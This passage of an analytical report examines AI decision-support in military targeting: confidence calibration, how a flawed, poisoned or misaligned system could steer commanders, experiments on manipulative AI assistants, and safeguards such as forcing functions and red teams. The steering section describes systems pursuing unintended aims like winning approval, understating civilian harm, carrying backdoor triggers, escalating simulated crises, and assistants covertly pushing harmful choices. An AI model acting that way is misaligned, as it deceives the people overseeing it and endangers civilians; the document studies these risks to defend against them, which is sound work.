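The commander would have done better to refuse every strike, but could not have known this from the screen, because a 90% label looks the same whether or not it is calibrated.

It takes many outcomes to show that a confidence label is wrong. If a calibrated system made only ten recommendations labelled 90%, it would still get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time, so a poor run of ten is weak evidence that the label is wrong. With 100 recommendations, it would almost never get 70 or fewer right by chance. Even a good overall record can hide a weakness. If a system is right on 86 of 90 daytime images and 4 of 10 night-time ones, its 90% label is accurate on average, but the system is wrong on most of the night-time images.

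People are often badly calibrated too, so a commander's own feeling of certainty is a weak check on a system's label. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed 63,130 estimates by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 58% of the time. Two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. However, these were quick survey answers rather than staff work, and an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found underconfidence instead.

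Calibrated percentages lose information when software turns them into words or colours. The table applies the directive's bands to four calibrated estimates.

| Estimate | Label | Wrong in every 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | Likely | 44 |
| 79% | Likely | 21 |
| 81% | Very likely | 19 |
| 94% | Very likely | 6 |

The label "likely" can cover estimates of both 56% and 79%, which differ by 23 mistakes in every hundred. If the display shows "likely" in amber and "very likely" in green, a target could change colour when its estimate rises from 79% to 81%, a difference of only two mistakes in every hundred. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested the effect of rounding estimates into categories like these on 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and found that it consistently reduced accuracy.

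The cut-off also implies a judgment about harm. A cut-off of 80% suits a commander who considers a wrong strike four times as bad as missing a real target. If a wrong strike is nine times as bad, as in the earlier aircraft example, the chance of being right has to exceed 90%, and a chance labelled "very likely" may be below that.

### How people read a language model's confidence

A language model can express confidence as a percentage or in phrases such as "I'm fairly sure", or it can simply write a fluent explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in models' answers with the models' internal confidence, a probability that researchers can extract from the model. They called the difference the calibration gap. They also measured a discrimination gap, the difference in how well people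 and models can tell correct answers from wrong ones.

People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people judged the answers' accuracy better. A long, well-written rationale for a strike could therefore influence a commander much as a high confidence label would.

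A model's stated confidence may also be wrong. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a Carnegie Mellon University study in which people and four language models predicted how well they would do at tasks such as trivia questions. Both tended to be overconfident. The models in these studies are older than current ones, so the size of the error may have changed.

Knowing how confident an AI system is doesn't always help people make better decisions. In a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy, people predicted strangers' incomes with help from an AI system. Seeing the system's confidence helped them decide when to trust it, but did not make their final predictions more accurate. Overruling a system after seeing a low confidence label helps only if the person can judge that case better than the system can.

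Sunnie Kim and colleagues had a more encouraging result in 2024, when 404 people answered medical questions with an AI system's help. Phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" in the system's answers made participants less likely to agree with it and more accurate overall. The participants could also look things up themselves, which a commander with two minutes to decide may be unable to do.

A label can also affect how sure people feel about their own judgment. Jingshu Li and colleagues found in 2025 that people's self-confidence moved toward the confidence an AI system displayed, and that this effect could persist after they no longer had the system. Immediate feedback on whether decisions were correct weakened the effect. An overconfident system might therefore leave a commander too sure of decisions made without it. None of these experiments tested officers. Together, they suggest that displaying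 a confidence level can improve people's decisions or only change how often they agree with the system, depending largely on what else they know.

### Confidence in a whole course of action

Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can* reports that in the 1970s the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, wondered why his analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters do. Forecasters can compare thousands of predictions with the next day's weather, but a commander carries out a course of action once and never learns what the rejected ones would have achieved.

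Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that he was in the compound at 95%. The agency's deputy director said 60%, and other analysts said 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). Bin Laden was there, but that doesn't prove 95% was the best estimate from the evidence, since events with a 60% chance also happen more often than not. President Obama asked why the estimates differed, a question that a single averaged label would have given him no reason to ask. The deputy director explained that the failure over Iraq's supposed weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence, while the counterterrorism team had recent successes behind it.

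A figure of "95% confidence" beside a course of action could mean the chance that it succeeds, or the chance that it is better than the alternatives. Suppose software simulates two plans 10,000 times each, and plan A succeeds 5,200 times and plan B 4,800. These results make it almost certain that A is better in the simulation, although A fails nearly half the time. Friedman and colleagues note that General McChrystal similarly called his 2009 request for 40,000 more troops in Afghanistan the "best prospect for success" without saying how good that prospect was.

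A success rate from a simulation is also only as reliable as the simulation. It can match the results of thousands of further runs and still be wrong about the chance of success against a real enemy, who may behave differently from the simulated one.

Testers can check predictions about a plan's individual steps, such as whether a bridge will hold or a convoy will arrive on time, more easily than predictions about the whole plan, because similar events happen often. But high confidence in each step doesn't justify high confidence in the plan. If five independent steps must all succeed and each has a 90% chance, the plan has a 59% chance. A screen that showed five green labels, or averaged them, would make the plan look much more likely to succeed than it is.

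Kent wanted analysts to write only that something was "possible" when the evidence couldn't support odds. A planning tool could likewise leave the confidence box empty. But Kent wrote that when his office tried to refuse an estimate, officials would threaten to get one from people who knew far less.

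## Could a flawed or misaligned system steer decisions that humans formally make?

In a hypothetical example, a targeting system lists a supply truck above a missile launcher that matters far more to the battle. Both targets are real and their locations are correct. The commander has aircraft for only one strike and hits the truck.

The developers may have made a mistake or chosen a poor objective, such as a score that rewards targets the system can confirm quickly. An enemy may have tampered with the training data so that launchers of this type score low. Or training may have given the system an aim that nobody asked for, such as getting its recommendations approved, which could favor trucks if commanders approve strikes on them more readily. The list looks the same in every case, so the commander can't tell from it alone which fault is responsible.

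| Source of the steering | Who intends the result | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|
| Error or badly chosen objective | Nobody | The scoring rule or the data |
| Tampering | An adversary | The security breach and whatever the adversary altered |
| The system's own aims | No person, though the system acts to bring it about | The training that produced the aim |

The source of the problem also affects what happens once officers start to question strikes on trucks. A faulty scoring rule will go on ranking trucks first, and somebody will probably notice the pattern. An adversary who still has access could switch to another method, as could a system with its own aims if it were capable enough to predict how the officers would react.

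Rosen and Anderson-Samways instead treat tampering as one category and group bad objectives and unintended aims together as misalignment. Bad objectives and unintended aims can be hard to separate. One of their examples is a system that plays down expected civilian harm when accurate figures would complicate the mission. No developer would write that objective down, but training could produce it if the people rating the system's answers preferred good news. A practical way to tell the two apart is to check whether correcting the written objective would stop the behaviour.

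Rosen and Anderson-Samways also cite research in which leading language models tended to escalate simulated nuclear crises with time limits. A model with that tendency could fill a list of options with uses of force even if no one intended it to. They say researchers have observed these kinds of failure in experiments with leading AI models, but their claim that the same failures would affect commanders is an inference, though a plausible one.

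An adversary could corrupt a model's training data, feed it false sensor readings, or alter it so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, argues that military competition increasingly centres on the "decision-space", which opponents can shape, contest and degrade. This argument is a forecast, not evidence that such attacks have happened. But adversaries have a motive to try them, since getting an enemy's system to rank their launchers lower as targets may be cheaper than defending the launchers.

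An AI system can steer a decision without manipulating the person who makes it. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasons. They define an AI system's output as manipulative if it exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to weaken a person's decision-making. This definition depends on likely effect rather than intent, so a carelessly designed scoring rule could produce manipulative output even if nobody meant it to. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion is hard to sustain in practice.

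### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole describe how someone can keep formal authority, the right to decide, while losing real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to learn what the available projects are worth. If the superior succeeds, she picks the project she likes best. If she fails, she approves the subordinate's proposal, provided their interests are close enough that following it is better than doing nothing. She can still overrule the subordinate at any time, but she has no reason to when she doesn't know what the projects are worth.

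For a commander and a planning system, let *E* be the chance that the commander has worked out the options independently and *e* the chance that the system has a proposal:

share of decisions the system controls = (1 − *E*) × *e*

In a hypothetical example, a system makes a recommendation on each of the 100 strike requests that arrive every day, and the commander has time to study only 25 of them. The system has real authority over the other 75%. If the number of requests doubles and the commander can still study only 25, the system's share rises to 87.5%, although the commander's formal powers haven't changed. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority, and commanders at war often face both.

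Losing real authority does no harm if the system recommends what the commander would have chosen anyway. In the model, it can even help, because subordinates work harder to find good projects when their superior is less likely to overrule them. Software doesn't work harder when commanders defer to it, but the benefit may still apply to the staff officers who work alongside it.

### Steering a commander who knows the rule

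A system can steer even a commander who reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the system works. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) shows how this can happen, using the example of a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a suspect but must report the results honestly to a judge. The military version below is invented and uses the paper's numbers.

Suppose a commander will strike a contact only if it is at least 50% likely to be hostile, and 30 of every 100 contacts are hostile. With no further information, the commander strikes none of them. With perfect information, the commander strikes the 30 hostile ones. A system designed to maximize strikes labels all 30 hostile contacts as threats, along with 30 of the other 70. A contact labeled a threat is then 50% likely to be hostile, so the commander strikes all 60.

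| Label | Hostile | Not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Threat" | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| "Clear" | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The commander knows this rule, works out that a contact labelled "threat" has a 50% chance of being hostile, and strikes. The system therefore brings about 60 strikes, twice as many as perfect information would, by giving the same label to 30 hostile contacts and 30 harmless ones even though it could have told them apart.

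A threshold of 50% means that the commander considers a wrong strike exactly as bad as a correct one is good. On that scale, the labels are worth nothing:

never striking: 0

striking every "threat": 30 − 30 = 0

striking with perfect information: 30

The room for steering depends on how demanding the commander is. If *p* is the share of contacts that are hostile and *t* is the commander's threshold, with *p* below *t*:

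largest share of contacts struck = *p* ÷ *t*

A threshold of 75% limits the system to 40 strikes in 100, and a threshold of 90% limits it to 33, only three more than with perfect information.

This result involves no bias or false statement, so it would not count as manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition. It could also arise without a hostile designer, because a developer who fears blame for missed threats might adopt the same labelling rule in good faith.

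Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender commits to a rule and the receiver understands it. Real commanders will often know less about the rule. A commander who takes "threat" to mean 90% likely would strike the same 60 contacts with far more confidence than one who understood the rule, as happens with a badly calibrated label. They also assume that the receiver has no other source of information, but a commander in a headquarters usually does.

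### Experiments on AI influence

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained algorithms to steer people toward particular behaviour in simple computer tasks. In one task, 157 people chose repeatedly between two squares and saw a smiley face when a choice was rewarded. The algorithm had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square and could control only when they were available. Participants picked its target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest. An auditor who only counted the rewards assigned to each square would not have detected the steering.

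In another task, people had to press a key for a common signal and hold back for a rare one. When an algorithm set the timing of the rare signals without changing their number, 139 participants averaged 11.7 errors in 350 trials. With random timing, the average was 9.5.

Dezfouli and colleagues also used a ten-round investment game in which an algorithm decided how much of each person's investment to pay back. One version, designed to earn as much as possible, played 209 people and earned significantly more than a partner that played at random. Another, designed to equalize earnings, played 155 people and narrowed the earnings gap between the two players. The same technique can therefore be used for good or bad ends.

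These tasks involved rapid, repeated choices, and the squares task paid a cent for each smiley face. A commander who spends an afternoon on three courses of action is in a very different position from the participants. An officer who reviews hundreds of proposed targets in a shift is in a more similar position, but doesn't get instant feedback.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied how conversation with an AI assistant influences decisions. Each of 233 adults considered three everyday decisions, either about purchases or about personal troubles such as a conflict with a friend. Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

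One assistant had instructions to help. Two others had a hidden aim of moving people toward a particular harmful option, and one of these also had a list of psychological tactics.

| Change after the conversation | Helpful assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim plus tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
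| Personal troubles: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Personal troubles: moved to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for harmful moves in the purchase decisions, 62.3% with the assistant that had a hidden aim and 35.8% with the helpful one. That gap is still large, at about 27 percentage points rather than 33.

The list of tactics did not lead more people to harmful options, and it may have made people more suspicious of the assistant. In the purchase decisions, 28.9% of participants who talked to the assistant with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those who talked to the assistant without them. More than three-quarters of participants still found each assistant helpful.

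The purchases were hypothetical and the products had no brand names, so participants had little information beyond what the assistant told them. A move from one harmful option to another counted as harmful. The assistants were also free to invent facts, so the measured effect combines steering with false claims. Sabour and colleagues gave the assistants their hidden aim, so the experiment shows how much a system with such an aim can influence choices, but it doesn't show how likely a system is to acquire one.

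In the June 2026 preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Actual donations are better evidence than hypothetical purchases. But persuading someone in conversation differs from arranging a list of options, so the result applies mainly to systems that discuss options with a commander in ordinary language.

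### When the system is the one steered

The way people describe a situation to an AI model can change its recommendation. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, gave language models choices in moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. They then reworded each case to favour the option the model had rejected, without changing the facts. On average, 28.6% of decisions changed.

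Plain paraphrases of the same cases also changed many decisions, so part of that instability was unrelated to slant. The ranges below cover the three small open models in the main tests.

| Rewording | Decisions changed by the slanted version | Decisions changed by a plain paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Stressed different values | 36.3–47.2% | 18.0–21.5% |
| Stressed short-term or long-term effects | 23.0–37.9% | 15.9–23.3% |
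| Used more vivid language | 8.6–17.4% | 11.3–18.5% |

The paraphrase figures average about 18%, so slanted wording added roughly 10 percentage points. Vivid language added nothing. Hwang and colleagues report the same pattern in larger and commercial models. The paraphrase result may be more troubling for a headquarters, because an analyst with no agenda could change the recommendation just by wording the request differently.

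Jev, the decision model whose sentencing decisions varied with dice totals, was less affected by gain and loss wording than people are. According to *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, it chose the certain option every time when the 600-lives problem described outcomes as gains, and 97% of the time when the problem described them as losses. Most of the original participants gambled in the loss version. On this measure, a commander might get more consistent advice from Jev than from a staff officer.

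But the confidence that Jev reported fell from about 90% when the question was worded in terms of gains to between 16% and 25% when it was worded in terms of losses. On this scale, 0 means an even split. A commander could see the same recommendation marked as nearly certain or as barely better than a coin toss, depending on the wording. In an adapted version of the problem, loss wording raised Jev's confidence, so research on people would not have predicted the direction of the effect.

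The order of the options could also change Jev's choice. In one task, it chose between a programme that eliminated one risk completely and another that reduced overall harm more. It picked the programme that reduced overall harm more 99.6% of the time when that programme was listed last, and 65.6% of the time when it was listed first.

A system with no aim of its own can still pass a slant in its inputs on to the commander. An analyst who favours a strike may introduce that slant by describing the situation in terms of the harm delay would cause. An adversary who expects software to summarise intercepted messages could plant wording in them to skew the summary.

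### Choice blindness

People sometimes fail to notice that they have received something other than what they chose, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Participants reported the switch in only 13% of trials, according to Grassi and colleagues (2025) in Frontiers in Psychology. In most of the other trials, they seemed to accept the photograph as their own choice and gave reasons for it.

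*Choice Blindness in a Military Setting* (2026), which the journal Human Factors published online on 27 April, extends the research to applied military contexts. The experiment with faces is a poor guide to how often officers would miss a switch. Officers are unlikely to overlook a change from a frontal assault to a withdrawal, but they could more easily miss a different munition or a slightly moved boundary on a map. Some participants in the face experiment may also have noticed the switch but not wanted to accuse the experimenter.

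Replacing an option that the commander has already approved is closer to overriding the decision than to steering it. The finding matters for steering mainly because it casts doubt on people's explanations of their own choices. A commander who picked the plan at the top of the list may sincerely cite the terrain and the enemy's reserves as reasons, without knowing whether the ranking had any effect. Interviews after an operation are therefore weak evidence of whether the ranking influenced the choice.

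Choice blindness may also affect the training of AI systems. Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) concludes that the setting in which developers collect these choices shapes them in ways that neither the people choosing nor standard measures can detect. If so, a system trained on officers' choices could learn preferences the officers never really had, and so have a badly chosen objective that everyone involved believed was correct.

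### Why a few reviewed decisions reveal little

Suppose commanders approve 50% of borderline strikes when they see a neutral screen and 55% when they see a slanted one. An experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none:

decisions per condition = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

The experiment needs about 3,120 decisions in all. The number falls quickly as the shift grows.

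| Approval rate with the slanted screen | Decisions needed per condition |
|---|---|
| 51% | about 39,200 |
| 55% | about 1,560 |
| 60% | about 385 |
| 70% | about 90 |

In 50 decisions made with the slanted screen, an inspector would find 27 or 28 approvals on average, instead of 25. Chance alone often moves such a count by three or four, so a shift this small would not show up quickly, though one as large as in Dezfouli and colleagues' squares task would.

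A slant is even harder to detect outside an experiment, because there is usually no neutral screen for comparison. Each approval may also look reasonable by itself, since a slight slant mostly changes cases where either decision was defensible. The total effect could still be large. If there were one decision for each of the 13,000 targets the Pentagon reported in Iran, a shift of five percentage points would change about 650 decisions.

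The software is much easier to test than the commanders who use it. The researchers who studied Jev collected 41,500 responses in six days. Testers could likewise give a planning tool thousands of invented cases and count how often it ranked trucks above launchers. However, they would miss tampering if none of their cases contained its trigger.

Testing the software would show whether its ranking is biased, but finding out whether that bias affects people's decisions requires having them use a realistic system. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, studied human judgment using a high-fidelity replica of an AI system for military targeting. With a similar replica, experimenters could randomly vary the ranking and measure how decisions changed.

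### What stands in the way of steering

Staff officers bring the commander information and options that the system didn't supply. In the labelling example, suppose the commander also hears from a radar operator who judges each contact correctly 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the system's. Relying only on the operator, the commander would strike 38 of every 100 contacts, 24 of them hostile. By choosing the labels most likely to produce strikes, the system could raise the number of strikes only to about 43. Without the operator, it could raise the number from 0 to 60.

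One independent and fairly reliable source therefore removes most of the system's influence in this example. The protection weakens if the radar operator has already seen the label or relies on the same sensor as the system.

Commanders who hold firm views or demand strong evidence before they strike are harder to sway. The experiment by Sabour and colleagues is consistent with this. Participants kept their original good choice in 29.9% of decisions about personal troubles but in only 12.6% of those about purchases. The researchers suggest that people rely more on their own intuition in personal matters.

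Firm views protect people less well when a system's output confirms those views. A commander who already favours an assault has little reason to question a low casualty estimate for it. The commander's view may also come partly from the system, if the commander has spent months looking at its picture of the enemy.

A system might lack the data to predict what would sway a particular commander. In Dezfouli and colleagues' squares task, the algorithm that steered people learned from the recorded choices of 484 others. When the researchers tried it on a simple learning program, the program picked the target only 55% of the time, so a method that works on one kind of chooser can largely fail on another. There is no comparable record of commanders choosing between whole courses of action. Decisions on individual targets are far more numerous, and software could log them.

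Detailed knowledge isn't always necessary, however. In the task with rare signals, the algorithm had an effect, though a small one, without any information about how the person was responding. Sabour and colleagues' assistant did as well without a list of tactics as with one, but it had access to each participant's personality scores.

People may also distrust AI in strike decisions. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, points to a study comparing AI advice with advice from human analysts. According to a reader's summary beneath his post, people preferred the human analysts, but less strongly when they could see more about the AI's inputs. This algorithm aversion would limit how far a flawed or misaligned system could steer decisions. If showing the inputs reduces the aversion, showing a misleading selection of them might reduce it too.

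There appears to be no public record of an AI system deliberately steering a commander in any armed force. The evidence that AI systems can have aims of their own comes from laboratories, so this is a serious gap in the case that such aims could steer commanders' decisions. Errors and badly chosen objectives could steer decisions even if the system has no aims of its own, because every ranking system has a scoring rule that somebody could get wrong.

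The lack of recorded cases is only weak evidence that steering hasn't happened, since a small shift would be very hard to detect in ordinary reviews. But a claim that ordinary reviews could never contradict also deserves suspicion. A randomised experiment could test whether such steering occurs. If officers made several thousand decisions with a realistic system and slanting the display didn't detectably shift their choices, there would be much less reason to worry about small, hidden steering.

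## Which safeguards reduce steering, and what do they cost?

Some safeguards against steering change the display, which a designer has to do only once. Others require extra work from the commander or the staff on every decision. No published experiment appears to have tested all of these safeguards with officers, so most of the evidence comes from medicine and online volunteers.

| Safeguard | Effect it addresses | Main cost |
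|---|---|---|
| Outcomes stated as both gains and losses | Framing effects | A few extra words |
| Varied order | Order effects | Slower searches through long lists |
| No preselected option | Pull of defaults | A few seconds per decision |
| Ranges instead of single numbers | Anchoring | Harder to apply to fixed limits |
| Commander records an estimate and a preferred option first | Anchoring, automation bias | Time, and some good advice rejected |
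| Staff or a second system write options independently | Missing options | Duplicated work |
| Log of discarded options with reasons | Missing options | Reading time |

### Changing the display

A briefing on the 600 trapped soldiers could say that 200 live and 400 die under Plan A. The psychologist Anton Kühberger found in 1995 that the framing effect disappeared when such problems spelled out the full outcome of the certain option. This safeguard takes almost no effort, but a system could still shift the reference point in other ways, such as by opening with the soldiers already lost.

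The same choice of wording applies to a system's own record. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute told participants in a medical task either how often an AI system's recommendations were right or how often they were wrong. Stressing the risk of error did more to protect their decisions from the system's bias. A screen could therefore show both "wrong 1 time in 10" and "right 9 times in 10". Showing only the error rate would push commanders toward distrust, which is also a form of steering.

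Shuffling a list doesn't remove the order effect from any one decision, but it stops the same kind of option from benefiting every time. Shuffling works much better for three courses of action than for 300 targets. If an analyst has time to open only 20 of the 300, a random order gives the most important target a 1 in 15 chance of being among them. For long lists, software could shuffle only the entries with nearly equal scores. Reports of events should stay in chronological order, with times attached.

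Instructors might reduce over-reliance on a system by starting training with cases it gets wrong. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites research in which people relied more on a system, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. But people also tend to give a machine's failures too much weight, so starting with them could lead officers to reject good advice.

Removing preselection means leaving every box empty and drafting orders for all the leading options or for none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. This is more direct evidence that effort matters than the rough ratings by Jachimowicz and colleagues, although labelling data is very different from approving a strike.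 Making every option take equal effort slows the decision somewhat whenever the system's first choice was right.

Ranges show how uncertain a number is. Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc found in 2012 that people deciding whether to salt icy roads did better when a forecast gave the chance of freezing along with the temperature. But a range changes little if the approval rules don't use it. Under the earlier limit of 10 civilian deaths, a commander could still approve a strike whose estimate changed from "6" to "2 to 14, most likely 6". If the rule used the upper end of the range, the request would go to a higher headquarters, which would add protection and delay.

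### Answering before seeing the advice

Software can withhold its recommendation until the commander has entered an estimate and a preferred option. Researchers call such features cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick acceptance of a recommendation and make people think about the problem.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known test of the idea in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a substitute for it. A simulated AI system gave advice that was right on three-quarters of the questions. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait for the advice, or ask to see it. These three forcing designs worked about equally well.

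| Finding the ingredient | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong advice, but they still did much worse than people with no AI on questions where the advice was wrong. It had less effect on the harder task of getting both the ingredient and the substitute right. There, it reduced the share who followed wrong advice from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

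The overall accuracy hides a trade-off. The averages imply that after correct advice, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. Forcing therefore gained 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right. With *q* as the share of advice that is wrong, forcing raises accuracy if:

19 × *q* > 5 × (1 − *q*)

This holds when the system is wrong more than about 21% of the time. If following wrong advice is nine times as bad as missing good advice, the threshold drops to about 3%. The 5-point loss is small enough to be due to chance, but *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also identifies reduced reliance on correct advice as a drawback of forcing.

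Later results are mixed. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The designs were least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing worsened automation bias or added to alert fatigue, the habit of ignoring warnings because there are so many.

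*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a trade-off in which the most effective designs are often the most frustrating. In the 2021 data, people found the forcing designs more complex but were not clearly less willing to use them.

Experienced commanders may need this protection less. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that evidence of automation bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did a task from their own work. But experts can still be misled. In a trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course reasoned significantly worse about diagnoses when ChatGPT's suggestions contained deliberate errors. All of them had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

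Recording an answer first may also make people reluctant to change it. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists were reluctant to accept AI estimates that contradicted estimates they had made weeks earlier, whether or not the AI was right. A commander who has just announced a figure to the staff might be even more reluctant to change it, which is a reason to let commanders record their answers privately.

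The West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues had no group that saw the advice before answering, so it can't show how much answering first protects people from being steered.

The more obvious drawback is time. If a commander handles 100 strike requests a day and each estimate takes 30 seconds, recording an estimate for every request takes 50 minutes. Recording estimates for ten requests chosen at random takes five minutes. This would directly protect only those ten decisions, but the headquarters could still use the sample to measure how far the system moves the commander's estimates.

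### Arguing against the number

A commander who has already seen the system's estimate can still list reasons why it might be wrong, which psychologists call considering the opposite. In 2000, Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer asked car experts to value a used car after hearing a high or a low price. The price influenced experts much less if they first had to say why it might be inappropriate. This fits the theory that people who hear a number think of evidence that supports it, because the exercise makes them think of evidence against it too.

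Asking people for too many reasons can backfire. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker reported in 2002 that people who had to think of many ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the outcome was predictable. They seem to have concluded that there were few good reasons because they found it hard to think of them.

The technique can also make people discard useful information. In the earlier valley example, a commander who argues against the system's figure until he dismisses it entirely will stay at 800 troops, although the best combined estimate was 880. Questioning both the system's figure and his own would be fairer, but it takes longer.

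Cohen and colleagues taught Army officers a similar method in 90 minutes. In their "crystal ball" drill, an officer picks an assessment that seems certain, such as where the enemy will cross a river. An imaginary, infallible source then says the assessment is wrong, and the officer has to explain how. The source rejects that explanation, and the officer has to give another. One class thought of nine reasons the river crossing might not happen, including that the enemy might lack bridging equipment or cross by air.

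The study compared 29 officers who received the training at one Army post with eight untrained officers at another. The trained officers did not produce significantly more or better arguments, although the study concluded that their arguments were better. Their assessments were significantly more accurate on two of eight problems. If the training had no effect and the tests were independent, two or more significant results in its favour would occur about 2% of the time.

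Those two results are weak evidence. Only about half of the officers faced each problem after the training, and judging from the averages, each comparison included just four untrained officers. Accuracy was also measured by closeness to one retired general's ratings, and a second expert agreed with those ratings only moderately. However, the training did not make officers less confident overall, and 26 of the 29 thought it might be useful in the field.

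### Getting options from someone else

A careful commander with a neutral display still can't choose an option that nobody has put forward. The staff can add options by writing their own courses of action, preferably before they open the software's list. In a 1991 study, David Jansson and Steven Smith found that engineers who had seen an example design tended to copy its features, including its faults. Independent planning takes some of the time the software was meant to save, but even one officer writing one plan alone would provide a check.

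A second AI system is cheaper than a second staff, but it may miss the same options. If each system misses a good plan with probability *p*, and *r* is the correlation between their misses:

chance that both miss it = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose two systems each miss the plan 20% of the time. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it 4% of the time. This rises to 12% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5, and to 20% if the correlation is 1, in which case the second system adds nothing.

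The correlation is probably high because developers train many language models on much of the same text, and a headquarters would probably give both systems the same doctrine and sensor data. The same analyst may also write both requests, with the same restrictions. Consistent with this, Jiang and colleagues found that different models give strikingly similar answers. The second system is more useful if it gets a different request, such as one for plans that involve waiting or negotiating.

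A log of discarded options also helps. In the earlier example of the battalion with five courses of action, the log would list resupply with its low score, and the commander could bring it back. But the log cannot include plans that the software never generated. A language model's stated reason for dropping a plan may also not be the real cause, since the model produces that explanation in the same way as any other text.

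Dozens of rejected plans would take too long to read. A short log could show the best rejected plan of each kind, though someone then has to define the kinds.

### Multiple advocacy and red teams

In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed multiple advocacy, a process in which advisers argue for different options in front of the leader. A neutral manager makes sure each option gets a competent defence. George set three conditions: the advocates must have roughly equal power, information, staff support and skill; the leader must take part; and there must be enough time to debate.

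A planning system can give an advantage to the officer who supports its top option. That officer arrives with maps, casualty figures and a finished plan, while one who disagrees may have only an objection. A headquarters could reduce this advantage by assigning an officer to each option and letting all of them use the software to develop their cases. This would take hours, and it would fail if the commander had already decided.

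The usual objection is that dissent becomes a ritual. George Ball sincerely opposed escalation in Vietnam, but officials came to treat him as the resident devil's advocate. James Thomson, a former White House official, wrote in 1968 that this let everyone feel they had heard the other side. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that sincere dissenters stimulated better thinking in groups than people playing devil's advocate. A commander should therefore look for an officer who prefers another plan before assigning someone to argue for one.

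Armed forces also use red teams, groups that attack a plan or play the enemy. In Millennium Challenge, an American war game in 2002, retired Marine general Paul Van Riper led the enemy side and sank 16 US warships in a simulated surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships because the exercise had other things to test, but they also restricted his later moves, and he gave up his role. The exercise shows that a red team can succeed without changing much.

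Before an operation, a red team could look for cases in which the decision-support software omits a good option or ranks a poor one first. Developers can reproduce such a failure, so it is harder to dismiss than a difference of opinion.

### Should AI only generate options?

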